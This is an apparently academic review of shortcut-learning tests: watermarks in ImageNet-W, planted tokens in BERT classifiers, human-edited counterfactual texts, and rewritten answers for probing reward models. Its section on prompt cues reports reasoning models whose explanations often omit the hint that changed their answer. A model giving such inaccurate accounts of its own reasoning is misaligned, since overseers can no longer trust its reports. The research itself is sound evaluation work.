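Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W to separate the watermark from the box. It is a copy of the whole validation set (50,000 images) with a watermark on every picture. The text is 捷径, Chinese for "shortcut", written three times in a row in a thin, white typeface at about 50% opacity. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the font size is 36, and the text starts 1% of the way across and 40% of the way down, so the six characters span almost the full width. For models that take larger images, they enlarged the font to keep it at about 16% of the image's width.

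The paper's two main measures are both accuracy with the watermark minus accuracy without it. The IN-W gap is this difference over all 1,000 classes, and the Carton gap is the difference on the carton photographs alone. The paper also reports how much the watermark raises the average predicted probability of "carton" over all the images.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | IN-W gap (points) | Carton gap (points) | Rise in probability of "carton" (points) |
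|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | 7.56 |
| RegNet, 32 GF | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | 3.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | 1.20 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | 0.43 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |

The first four models learned only from labeled ImageNet photographs. MAE first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of those photographs, and SWAG first trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The two CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet and classified each photograph by matching it to class names. Li and colleagues found watermarked pictures of cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some CLIP models, which could explain why these models also respond to the watermark.

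The models date from 2022 or earlier, and the effect was very common at the time. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the models in the main comparison lost an average of about 11 points.

### Why lost accuracy doesn't identify the shortcut

Any text across the middle of a photograph can lower accuracy, because it hides part of the object and adds edges that don't belong to it. This should make cartons harder to recognize too. A network that treats the watermark as a sign of a carton should instead get worse on other classes and better on cartons. Palepu and Beam could make the same distinction with their symbols on X-rays.

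The same model can seem almost unaffected by the watermark when judged by one gap and strongly affected when judged by the other. MAE's IN-W gap was only 3.5 points of lost accuracy, about an eighth of ResNet-50's loss, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points, not far below ResNet-50's 40.

ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The difference suggests that much of the loss came from photographs misclassified as something else, although an average probability isn't the same as the share of images labeled "carton". For the smaller CLIP model, the average probability of "carton" hardly changed over the whole set, so almost none of its 4.4-point loss can have come from photographs mistaken for cartons.

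The Carton gap depends on only 50 photographs, so each one counts for two points. ResNet-50's +40 means it went from 24 correct to 44. CLIP's +12 is a net gain of six photographs, with a 95% interval of about ±9 points, or wider if some photographs also went from correct to incorrect. Starting accuracy also limits the gap, since a model that already recognizes 80% of the cartons can gain at most 20 points.

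With so few photographs, two models can have the same Carton gap even when their probabilities change by different amounts. Two CLIP models with the same design but different training data both had a Carton gap of +12, but the average probability of "carton" on the carton photographs rose by 1.8 points for one and 13.8 for the other. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set with only ten carton photographs, both models had a Carton gap of zero, although the same probability rose by 4.2 and 9.4 points.

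Another useful measure would be the number of photographs of other objects that the model labels "carton" once they have the watermark. It would use nearly all 50,000 images, and the carton class would not limit how high it could go.

### Changing the text

Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 with other watermark texts.

| Watermark text | IN-W gap (points) | Carton gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
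| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

The Chinese numbers, the English word and the Arabic word all lowered overall accuracy by about 6 to 8 points, but they raised accuracy on cartons by 22, 8 and 4 points respectively. The Japanese text lowered overall accuracy the least, yet it had a larger Carton gap than the English and Arabic texts. The Arabic word therefore probably doesn't trigger the shortcut more than the Japanese text does, although we would conclude that it did if we looked only at lost accuracy.

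Li and colleagues conclude that the network responds to the presence of a watermark rather than its content. The results only partly support this, because every text raised accuracy on cartons but the gain ranged from two photographs to 20. Real boxes often have printing on them, so a small rise with any text might not come from the watermarks in the training data. The much larger effect of the Chinese and Korean texts is better evidence for the shortcut. It also suggests that the network responds to dense, square characters in general, since the Korean text contains no Chinese characters.

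Li and colleagues chose the text in ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect of the seven, so the benchmark is closer to a worst case than to a typical watermark. A team that tested only English text would have found a Carton gap of 4 or 8 points and might have dismissed it as noise. Winkler and colleagues pasted six scale bars onto skin photographs, and their results showed the same danger of relying on one template.

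*MiMu* (2025) describes other variants of ImageNet that use copyright words such as "License" or web addresses as watermarks. These would be more realistic for photographs from English-language websites. ImageNet-W also uses only one position and one level of transparency, and a fainter watermark or one in a corner might have a much smaller effect. Researchers could test the effect of opacity by increasing it gradually, as Penzel and Denzler did with colored patches.

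### Other classes that respond to Chinese characters

If many of the misclassified photographs aren't labelled "carton", the networks must be assigning them to other classes. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for these classes in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They added a random string of seven characters at a random position in each of 998 photographs. They did this four times, with common Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and with digits.

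They then measured how well each network's raw score for each of the 1,000 classes separated watermarked photographs from clean ones. They reported this as an AUC, which is above 0.5 if the watermark tends to raise the score and below 0.5 if it tends to lower it.

Chinese characters produced much higher AUCs than the other three kinds of text. The classes that responded to them included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious link to writing. The other texts drew the strongest responses from classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. In GoogLeNet, an older network, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters. The scores for some classes fell rather than rose when the characters appeared.

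The strings and positions were random, so these results don't depend on one phrase in one place. But they measure something different from the IN-W and Carton gaps. A class's raw score can rise without the network ever choosing that class, and if all the scores rose by the same amount, the predicted probabilities would not change. The AUCs identify classes that the network may choose more often when a watermark is added. Counting the changed predictions would show which of these it does choose more often.

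The response to Chinese characters can also carry over to new tasks. Bykov and colleagues froze the feature layers of the DenseNet-161 network, as Nauta and colleagues had done with VGG16, and trained a new last layer on a different set of 256 classes. The outputs for some of the new classes also responded to Chinese characters. Removing the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced this response, and removing up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

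### A rare watermark in a dataset average

ImageNet-W can detect the carton shortcut because every image has the watermark. Removing real watermarks from the validation set would not have revealed the shortcut, because none of the carton photographs in that set has a watermark. Even when an artifact appears in the data, a removal test can miss a model's reliance on it if the result is averaged over all images.

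Hinns and Martens (2024) use counterfactual frequency tables to find shortcuts in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. Each table lists the kinds of object in a set of images, such as "tree" or "watermark", and how often editing each one changes the predicted class. A segmentation program divides each image into labeled regions. A second program then edits one region at a time, and the classifier labels each edited image.

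Hinns and Martens trained a network to distinguish horses from zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs, or 5% of the whole training set. They removed the watermarks by inpainting them with a generator, and they blurred the other regions. Removing watermarks changed the prediction in only 1.2% of all training images, compared with 5.3% for blurring trees and 4.6% for blurring grass. The watermark ranked last among the seven objects that changed the prediction in more than 1% of images.

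They then counted only the images in which the program had found the object. The watermark rose to first place, with changed predictions in 24.5% of those images. The two figures are consistent, because

$$\text{flip rate over all images} = \text{share with the artifact} \times \text{flip rate among those},$$

and 5% of 24.5% is 1.2%. If a watermark appeared in one photograph in a thousand and removing it always changed the prediction, the overall flip rate would still be only 0.1%.

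The 24.5% needs its own control to show how much of it comes from the watermark itself. Blurring banners changed the prediction in 23.8% of the images that had one, and blurring rocks did so in 21.7%, though nobody had planted either as a shortcut. These figures can't serve as the control because blurring and inpainting are different edits. A suitable control would be inpainting a region of the same size and position in horse photographs without a watermark.

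Hinns and Martens also tested whether the watermark's position mattered, in a separate experiment with watermarks in 25% of the images, spread evenly over the four corners. Of the watermark-related changes, 29.6% came from the bottom left, 25.9% from the top left and 22.2% from each corner on the right. The slight skew to the left that they note could easily be chance, because these percentages match 8, 7, 6 and 6 out of 27 changes (or a multiple of these).

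A classifier's reliance on a watermark depends on the share of training images that carry it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes horse and zebra classifiers trained with watermarks on different shares of the images. At a share of about 25%, adding watermarks to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. At higher shares the change grew to 50 points, where the classifier labeled every image with a watermark a zebra and every image without one a horse. Heat maps already ranked the watermark among the two or three most important parts of the image at 25%, and its rank improved little at higher shares. The heat maps were therefore more useful for spotting the shortcut early, but the change in accuracy was a better measure of its strength.

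### Class names as watermarks

Some newer models can read the watermark, so its meaning can also mislead them. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapted ImageNet-W by printing the English name of one class on photographs of another. It compared CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 on ten classes with 50 test photographs each. CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from images and text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone.

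| Photographs | Watermark | Accuracy lost, CLIP | Accuracy lost, SigLIP 2 | Accuracy lost, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | "husky" | 42 points | 16 points | 0 points |
| Goldfish | "church" | 24 points | 12 points | 0 points |

Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 ignored the words because it had never learned to connect text with images. This seems plausible, especially since all three models were trained in a way that rewarded use of the watermarks. The researchers kept each model's main network fixed and trained a small classifier on top, using photographs and copies of them watermarked with the name of the correct class. DINOv2's classifier could therefore have learned the shortcut too if the network's features had made the words easy to tell apart.

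The losses for CLIP and SigLIP 2 are not typical, because Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the pairs of photograph and word that caused the largest losses, out of the 90 pairs that ten classes allow. The training with watermarks probably increased the losses as well, so they can't be compared with the IN-W gaps of the older models.

The drops in accuracy also don't show whether the model classified the cats as huskies. Cats and huskies look fairly similar, so a watermark that merely disturbed the model could make it mistake some cats for huskies. This is easy to check because each watermark names a class. If the model classified cats as huskies with the watermark "husky" and as tractors with the watermark "tractor", it would have to be using the words. A meaningless word of the same length would show how much the overlay alone lowers accuracy.

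Zaigrajew and colleagues used the watermarks mainly to test steering, or removing one direction from a network's internal representation of an image. They measured what share of the accuracy lost to the watermarks steering failed to recover. For SigLIP 2 and the cat photographs marked "husky", the direction found by a support vector machine, a standard classifier, detected the watermark well (an F1 score of 0.89), but removing it left 39% of the loss. Another method, LAT, used the main direction in which watermarked images differed from their clean versions. This direction detected the watermark poorly (0.51), but removing it left only 4% of the loss.

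The loss was only about eight cat photographs, so the percentages are rough. But the goldfish marked "church" gave a similar result, with 69% of the loss remaining for the support vector machine and 15% for LAT. How well a direction detects a watermark is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the predictions. This is a reason to be cautious about treating Bykov and colleagues' AUCs as a measure of shortcut reliance.

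## Inserted words and human-revised texts

Texts also have artifacts, which are words, names or phrases that occur with a label in the training data but don't determine it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found several in IMDb film reviews. They trained simple classifiers, which give each word a weight, to separate positive reviews from negative ones. The classifiers treated "romantic" and "lives" as signs of a positive review and "horror" and "script" as signs of a negative one, even though a horror film can be excellent.

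Adding a word to a sentence is even easier than printing a watermark on a photograph, but removing one is riskier because the rest of the sentence may depend on it.

### One sentence, several edits

The example uses an invented sentence from a positive review, "The film never gets boring." Inserting the artifact "horror" gives the second sentence in the table, and all later edits start from that one.

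| Edit | Result | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | The film never gets boring. | Positive |
| Insert "horror" | The horror film never gets boring. | Positive |
| Delete "horror film" | The never gets boring. | Unclear |
| Delete "never" | The horror film gets boring. | Negative |
| Revise, keeping the label | The romance never gets boring. | Positive |
| Revise, changing the label | The horror film soon gets boring. | Negative |

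Deleting "horror film" from "The horror film never gets boring" leaves "The never gets boring". If a classifier's output changes after the deletion, it may have relied on the deleted words, or it may be reacting to the broken grammar. The same uncertainty arises when an artifact is removed from a skin image and the gap is badly inpainted.

Deleting "never" keeps the sentence grammatical but reverses its meaning. "Never" may well be an artifact in other reviews, since it was among the words that Kaushik and colleagues' editors removed most often to make negative reviews positive. But in this review it decides the label, so deleting it can't show whether the classifier relies on a shortcut. A better test would be to add a sentence that doesn't affect the label, such as "I had never seen it before".

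In longer texts, deletion can also remove the evidence for the correct answer. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* describes training examples for systems that check claims against evidence.

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) keeps the original label when an edit adds a distracting sentence to the evidence, and changes it when an edit omits necessary information. In two of the three datasets, the new label is "not enough information".

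### Planting a token

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that appeared nowhere in the original data. A token is a word or other piece of text that a language model processes as one unit. The researchers used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full IMDb reviews, and Wikipedia comments that people had labeled as toxic or not.

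They planted three shortcuts in each dataset, one at a time. In the first and simplest, the token "#0" or "#1" determined the label by itself. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, both tokens appeared, and whichever came first determined the label.

To make a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues picked a text at random, inserted the tokens at random positions and labeled it according to the tokens, regardless of the text's original content. They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger. For the two shortcuts that needed a combination of tokens, they also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. Otherwise, a classifier could have used any unfamiliar token to recognize a synthetic example.

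BERT, a pretrained language model, and an LSTM, an older type of network, were each trained with and without the synthetic examples. On test texts that all contained the tokens, both models reached an average accuracy of over 99.9% when trained with the examples, compared with 50% when trained without them. On ordinary test texts, the planted shortcuts lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed them.

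The classifiers trained without tokens serve as reference models, and their score of 50% shows that they had no tendency to follow the planted rule. They could still have reacted to the tokens. Because the labels on these texts are random, a classifier that became more negative about any text with a strange token would also score 50%. Comparing its predictions on each text with and without the tokens would reveal such a reaction.

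Bastings and colleagues planted the shortcuts to evaluate salience methods, which score each word by how much it seems to contribute to a prediction. They measured what share of the top-ranked tokens were planted. For BERT, a method that uses the size of the gradient (how sensitive the output is to each token) reached at least 99% in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Another common method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, reached only 29% to 59%. On the LSTM, the second method was perfect for single-token shortcuts but fell as low as 35% for shortcuts that needed two tokens. Salience scores can therefore miss a shortcut that an insertion test detects easily.

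The planted tokens determined the label completely, whereas "horror" is only somewhat more common in negative reviews. The experiment shows that inserting tokens can detect a strong shortcut, but it doesn't show how much classifiers rely on the weaker correlations in ordinary text.

### Edits that should change the answer

Inserting "horror" should not change a classifier's prediction, but replacing "never" with "soon" should reverse it. A flip rate of 20% therefore means that the classifier reacted wrongly to a fifth of the edits if the correct label stayed the same, and to at least four fifths if the correct label changed.

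Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, associate the first failure with over-sensitivity and the second with under-sensitivity. Testing for only one can be misleading. A classifier that calls every review positive never reacts to an artifact, so it would pass any test whose edits preserve the label. Pérez-García and colleagues erased a collapsed lung from X-rays and kept the drain, an edit that changes the label.

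Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to edit IMDb reviews so that the opposite label became correct, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The workers replaced adjectives, put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and turned "3 stars out of 10" into "8 stars out of 10". Each revision took about five minutes. The result was 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, 488 of them for testing.

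The table shows accuracy on both versions of the test reviews. The last column is for classifiers trained on the original and revised training reviews together.

| Classifier | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Revised reviews, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.3% |
| LSTM (bidirectional) | 79.3% | 55.7% | 92.0% |
| ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 95.1% |

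Doubling the training data doesn't fully explain the improvement in the last column. When trained on the same number of reviews, all of them originals, the SVM reached only 54.3% on the revised reviews and BERT reached 86.1%.

The SVM's 51% looks like guessing, but it isn't. If the SVM had kept all its original predictions, it would have scored only 20%, because every correct prediction would have become wrong and every wrong one correct. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the originals, $r$ the accuracy on the revisions, $B$ the share of pairs with both predictions right and $W$ the share with both wrong. With two classes,

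$$a + r = 1 + B - W.$$

For the SVM, $B - W$ is 31%, so it classified both versions correctly in at least 31% of the pairs. For BERT, the minimum is about 70%.

A classifier can fail on a revised review because it relies on artifacts in the unchanged words or because it doesn't understand the new ones. Kaushik and colleagues found some evidence of artifacts when they cut the edited passages out of the training reviews. The remaining text should fit either label, yet the SVM and the LSTM trained on it still classified 57.8% and 60.2% of the complete original reviews correctly. BERT scored 49.2%, perhaps because the gaps in the text disrupted its training more.

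### When the classifier never sees the premise

Kaushik and colleagues also studied natural language inference. A classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. BERT, trained on 500,000 pairs from the SNLI dataset, classified 90.4% of the original test pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% on pairs in which workers had revised the hypothesis and to 54.3% on pairs in which they had revised the premise.

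An LSTM that received only the hypotheses predicted the correct label 69.0% of the time, about twice the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. On examples with revised premises, its accuracy was 15.4%, far below chance.

This figure is almost exactly what one would expect from the LSTM's original accuracy of 69%. Workers wrote two new premises for each hypothesis, one for each of the other two labels. The LSTM was given only the hypothesis, so it repeated its original answer both times. The 69% of answers that had been right were therefore wrong for both new premises. Each of the remaining 31% matched one of the two new labels, which gives an accuracy of half of 31%, or 15.5%.

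### Contrast sets written by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts rather than crowd workers make small edits to test examples from ten datasets. The experts were researchers who knew the task well, and often they had built the dataset. Most edits changed the correct answer but kept whatever artifacts the example contained. The experts did not choose edits by checking which ones a model got wrong, because that would have tailored the test to that model's weaknesses.

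An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right. The scores below are percentages, but the measure differs between tasks, so the drops aren't directly comparable.

| Dataset and task | Edited examples | Original score | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2, sentences about two images | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
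| IMDb, film reviews | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES, order of events | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English, sentence structure | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref, who or what a word refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES, applying a text to a situation | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
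| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The sentence-structure task shows why it helps to measure consistency. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", they describe the spaghetti. The model got both versions right in only 17.3% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it usually based its choice on the words before the final noun and hardly used the noun.

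Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. A model that gets each example right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get both examples in a pair right 64% of the time, but all six examples in a set of six only 26% of the time. BoolQ has nearly five edited examples per set and IMDb has one, so we can't conclude from consistency scores alone that the BoolQ model relies more on artifacts.

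The model might score lower on the edited examples because they are harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, with different people writing and answering the examples. Their score fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, compared with 9.6 for the model. On Quoref their score fell by 6.8 points, so greater difficulty may explain a good part of the model's 15.1-point drop.

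Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Changing one aspect of a restaurant review

An edit can also change the correct label slightly rather than reverse it. In *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and had crowd workers edit one aspect at a time: food, service, ambiance or noise. The workers made the aspect positive, made it negative or removed it from the review. The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts.

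One simplified example is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", rated four stars out of five. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, and leaving it out lowers it to three. Five workers labeled each text for all four aspects and its overall rating. The majority agreed with the intended change in 99% of the aspect edits.

The aspect labels also help show whether an edit changed more than the intended aspect. Abraham and colleagues paired two texts only if they came from the same original and their labels differed in a single aspect. This restriction matters because workers often had to rewrite much of a review to change one aspect.

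Food and service aren't artifacts, because they affect how good a meal was. The correct prediction gap is therefore the change in the human ratings, not zero. The table compares the change in human ratings with the change in BERT's predictions when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in human ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
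| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. But BERT's response to service was almost half a star larger than the human response, which may mean that BERT relied too much on service. A test that counted any change as an error would have marked all four responses wrong.

CEBaB's main purpose was to score methods that estimate a concept's effect on a model without using edited texts. The dataset includes edited texts, so researchers can compare each estimate with the actual change in the model's output. Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods and a simple baseline. To estimate how bad food would change the model's output for a review, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and otherwise similar aspects, then takes the difference between the model's outputs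 for the two reviews.

The baseline matched or beat all six methods at predicting the direction and size of the effects. INLP, the method that removes a concept from the model's internal representation, tied with it on direction. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the baseline used both the type of change the editor had made and predicted labels for all four aspects, while several of the other methods used neither. Still, the result is a reason to measure effects with real edits where possible.

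### How varied human edits are

People who must quickly edit a text to change its label tend to make the same few kinds of edit. Joshi and He argue that training on these edits can teach a classifier to ignore other words that affect the label. Suppose that editors always reverse the label by changing a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on these pairs may rely only on verbs and miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

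They show why with a simple linear model. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $x_u$ be a feature that the editors leave alone, with an average of $\mu_u$ when $y = 1$ and $-\mu_u$ when $y = -1$. Each edit reverses the label but leaves $x_u$ as it was. In the combined data, the covariance between the feature and the label is therefore

$$\text{Cov}(x_u, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_u - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_u = 0,$$

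and the best linear model gives $x_u$ no weight. This is the intended result if $x_u$ stands for the word "horror", but it does harm if $x_u$ is the number of children. In one version of the model, the features that should decide the label have a total squared strength of 1. Training on edited pairs then gives a larger error than training on ordinary data if the edited features account for less than about 0.77 of that total.

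Joshi and He found the same problem with real edits from Kaushik and colleagues' inference data. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time. After training on pairs that differed by inserted words, it correctly classified 79.3% of test examples with that kind of edit but only 55.0% of those with a negation edit. After training on ordinary examples, it scored 74.9% on the insertion edits and 69.3% on the negation edits.

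The edits also strengthened an existing artifact. Hypotheses with words such as "not" were mostly contradictions in the original data, and that share was even higher in the revised data. On test pairs that had a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on revised data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

One reply is that the problem is too little variety in the edits, rather than editing itself. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit but kept the number of examples the same, accuracy rose on a different collection of sentence pairs.

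Programs may be able to supply some of that variety. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to make larger, more natural changes to texts. Training on the results improved sentiment classification, in some settings more than training on human edits did. *CORE* (2022) describes a method that retrieves related texts to guide the edits. But this method's output contains more errors than human-written revisions do, and errors in the labels would be especially harmful in a test.

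Another reply is that this criticism mainly concerns training. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that training on edited examples had no advantage over training on the same amount of ordinary data, but it still defends such edits for testing. This seems right, because a failure on even a narrow set of well-checked edits is real, though a classifier that passes may still fail on kinds of edit that nobody tried.

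### Irrelevant cues in prompts

Researchers can insert a cue into a language model's prompt without retraining the model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Young inserted six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user, a visual pattern and a clue in the metadata.

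The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs (12 models, 498 questions and six hints), or about 29%. The rate may be higher among answers that could have changed, because a hint can't change an answer that already agrees with it.

It is unclear how much of the 29% comes from the hints' content. The published total of 41,832 runs equals one run without a hint and six with hints for each model and question, which leaves none for a control edit, such as a sentence of similar length that points to no answer. Some answers might have changed with any added text. Young set the models to choose their most likely output, which reduces random changes between runs but may not eliminate them.

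A suggested answer isn't always an artifact, since it can be reasonable to give some weight to a recommendation from someone who knows the subject. A visual pattern among the answer options is more clearly an artifact, because it has nothing to do with the question.

Reading a model's explanation can't replace comparing its answers, because the explanation may not mention the hint that changed them. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young also summarizes a study by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages are less certain than the flip rate because someone has to judge what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

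A cue can affect a model's behavior without suggesting an answer. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for prompts that are unrelated to the task but still steer a model toward a chosen behavior. The search needs only the model's outputs, and it succeeded on models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. It ranks candidate prompts by their effect on labeled examples and keeps the most effective ones, so these prompts, like the Chinese text in ImageNet-W, are closer to a worst case than to the irrelevant text in an ordinary prompt.

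## Rewritten answers scored by reward models

A reward model takes a question and an answer and scores how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, making answers with high scores more likely. If the score depends on length, training will produce longer answers, whether or not they are more helpful. Testing reward models for such shortcuts is harder than inserting a single word into a text, because making an answer longer or more formal means rewriting much of it.

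Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one. Training fits the reward $R$ so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2))}},$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers. A difference in reward is therefore a logit.

People's choices between answers can contain shortcuts that a reward model learns. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer in a pair had a structured format such as a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can use the format to predict such choices. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also includes paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the possible shortcuts.

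Longer answers often contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real quality. The correct gap for length is therefore not always zero, just as it wasn't for food or service in CEBaB's restaurant reviews. It should be about zero if the extra words are filler.

### Rewriting the rewrite

The simplest test compares the average reward of long and short answers in a dataset, but the long answers may also be better. Sorting X-rays by whether they show a drain has the same flaw. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to be longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else".

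GPT-4o made other changes anyway, such as correcting spelling, dropping leftover HTML tags and making the tone slightly more formal, and any of these could affect the reward. RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite its first rewrite back to the original length, then compares the rewards of the two rewrites. Both are in GPT-4o's style, so the effects of that style should tend to cancel.

Let $w = 1$ for a long answer and $w = 0$ for a short one, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be answer $y$ rewritten to have attribute $w$. The gap for one answer is

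$$\hat\tau = \begin{cases} R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is long} \\ R(x, \text{Re}(y,1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is short.} \end{cases}$$

Averaging over the originally long answers estimates the effect of length on those answers, which corresponds to removal. Averaging over the originally short answers corresponds to injection.

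The method rests on two assumptions. One is that the reward is a sum of two parts,

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_\xi(x, \xi),$$

where $W$ is the attribute under test, $Z$ is everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ is everything it may change by accident, such as spelling. The other is that every rewrite draws its new $\xi$ from the same distribution, whatever the original looked like and whichever way the rewrite goes. The expected gap is then

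$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}R_\xi\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}R_\xi\big] = R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z),$$

which is the effect of length alone.

In this invented example, the question is why honey doesn't spoil.

| Version | Text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original, short | honey dosent spoil becuase theres hardly any water in it | 2.0 |
| Rewrite, long | Honey does not spoil because there is hardly any water in it, even if you keep it in a cupboard for a very long time. | 3.1 |
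| Double rewrite, short | Honey does not spoil because there is hardly any water in it. | 2.9 |

The rewrite scores 3.1 and the original scores 2.0, so the naive gap is 1.1. The double rewrite scores 2.9, so the corrected gap is 0.2. The other 0.9 comes from better spelling and punctuation, which is why the double rewrite scores higher than the original even though they are about the same length.

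If the original had instead been the long version, with the same kind of spelling mistakes and a reward of 2.2, the shortened rewrite would score 2.9 and the double rewrite 3.1. The corrected gap would still be 3.1 − 2.9 = 0.2, but the naive gap would be 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so length would appear to lower the reward.

### Tests where the effect is roughly known

One of RATE's tests uses an attribute that should hardly matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review starts with "Imagine" and contains scrambled words such as "yoru". GPT-4o changed the first word to "Picture" but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from 0.064 to 0.096. When GPT-4o changed the first word back to "Imagine", the reward was 0.095. Judging by the first rewrite alone, starting with a vowel would seem to lower the reward by 0.032, but the difference between the two rewrites is only 0.001.

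In another test, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Because the classifier judges sentiment accurately, they assumed that length has almost no effect on its score. They drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews and raised the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100%, and lowered it among the negative ones from 50% to 0%. The naive comparison of long and short reviews then showed a large effect of length, because by the end every long review was positive. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

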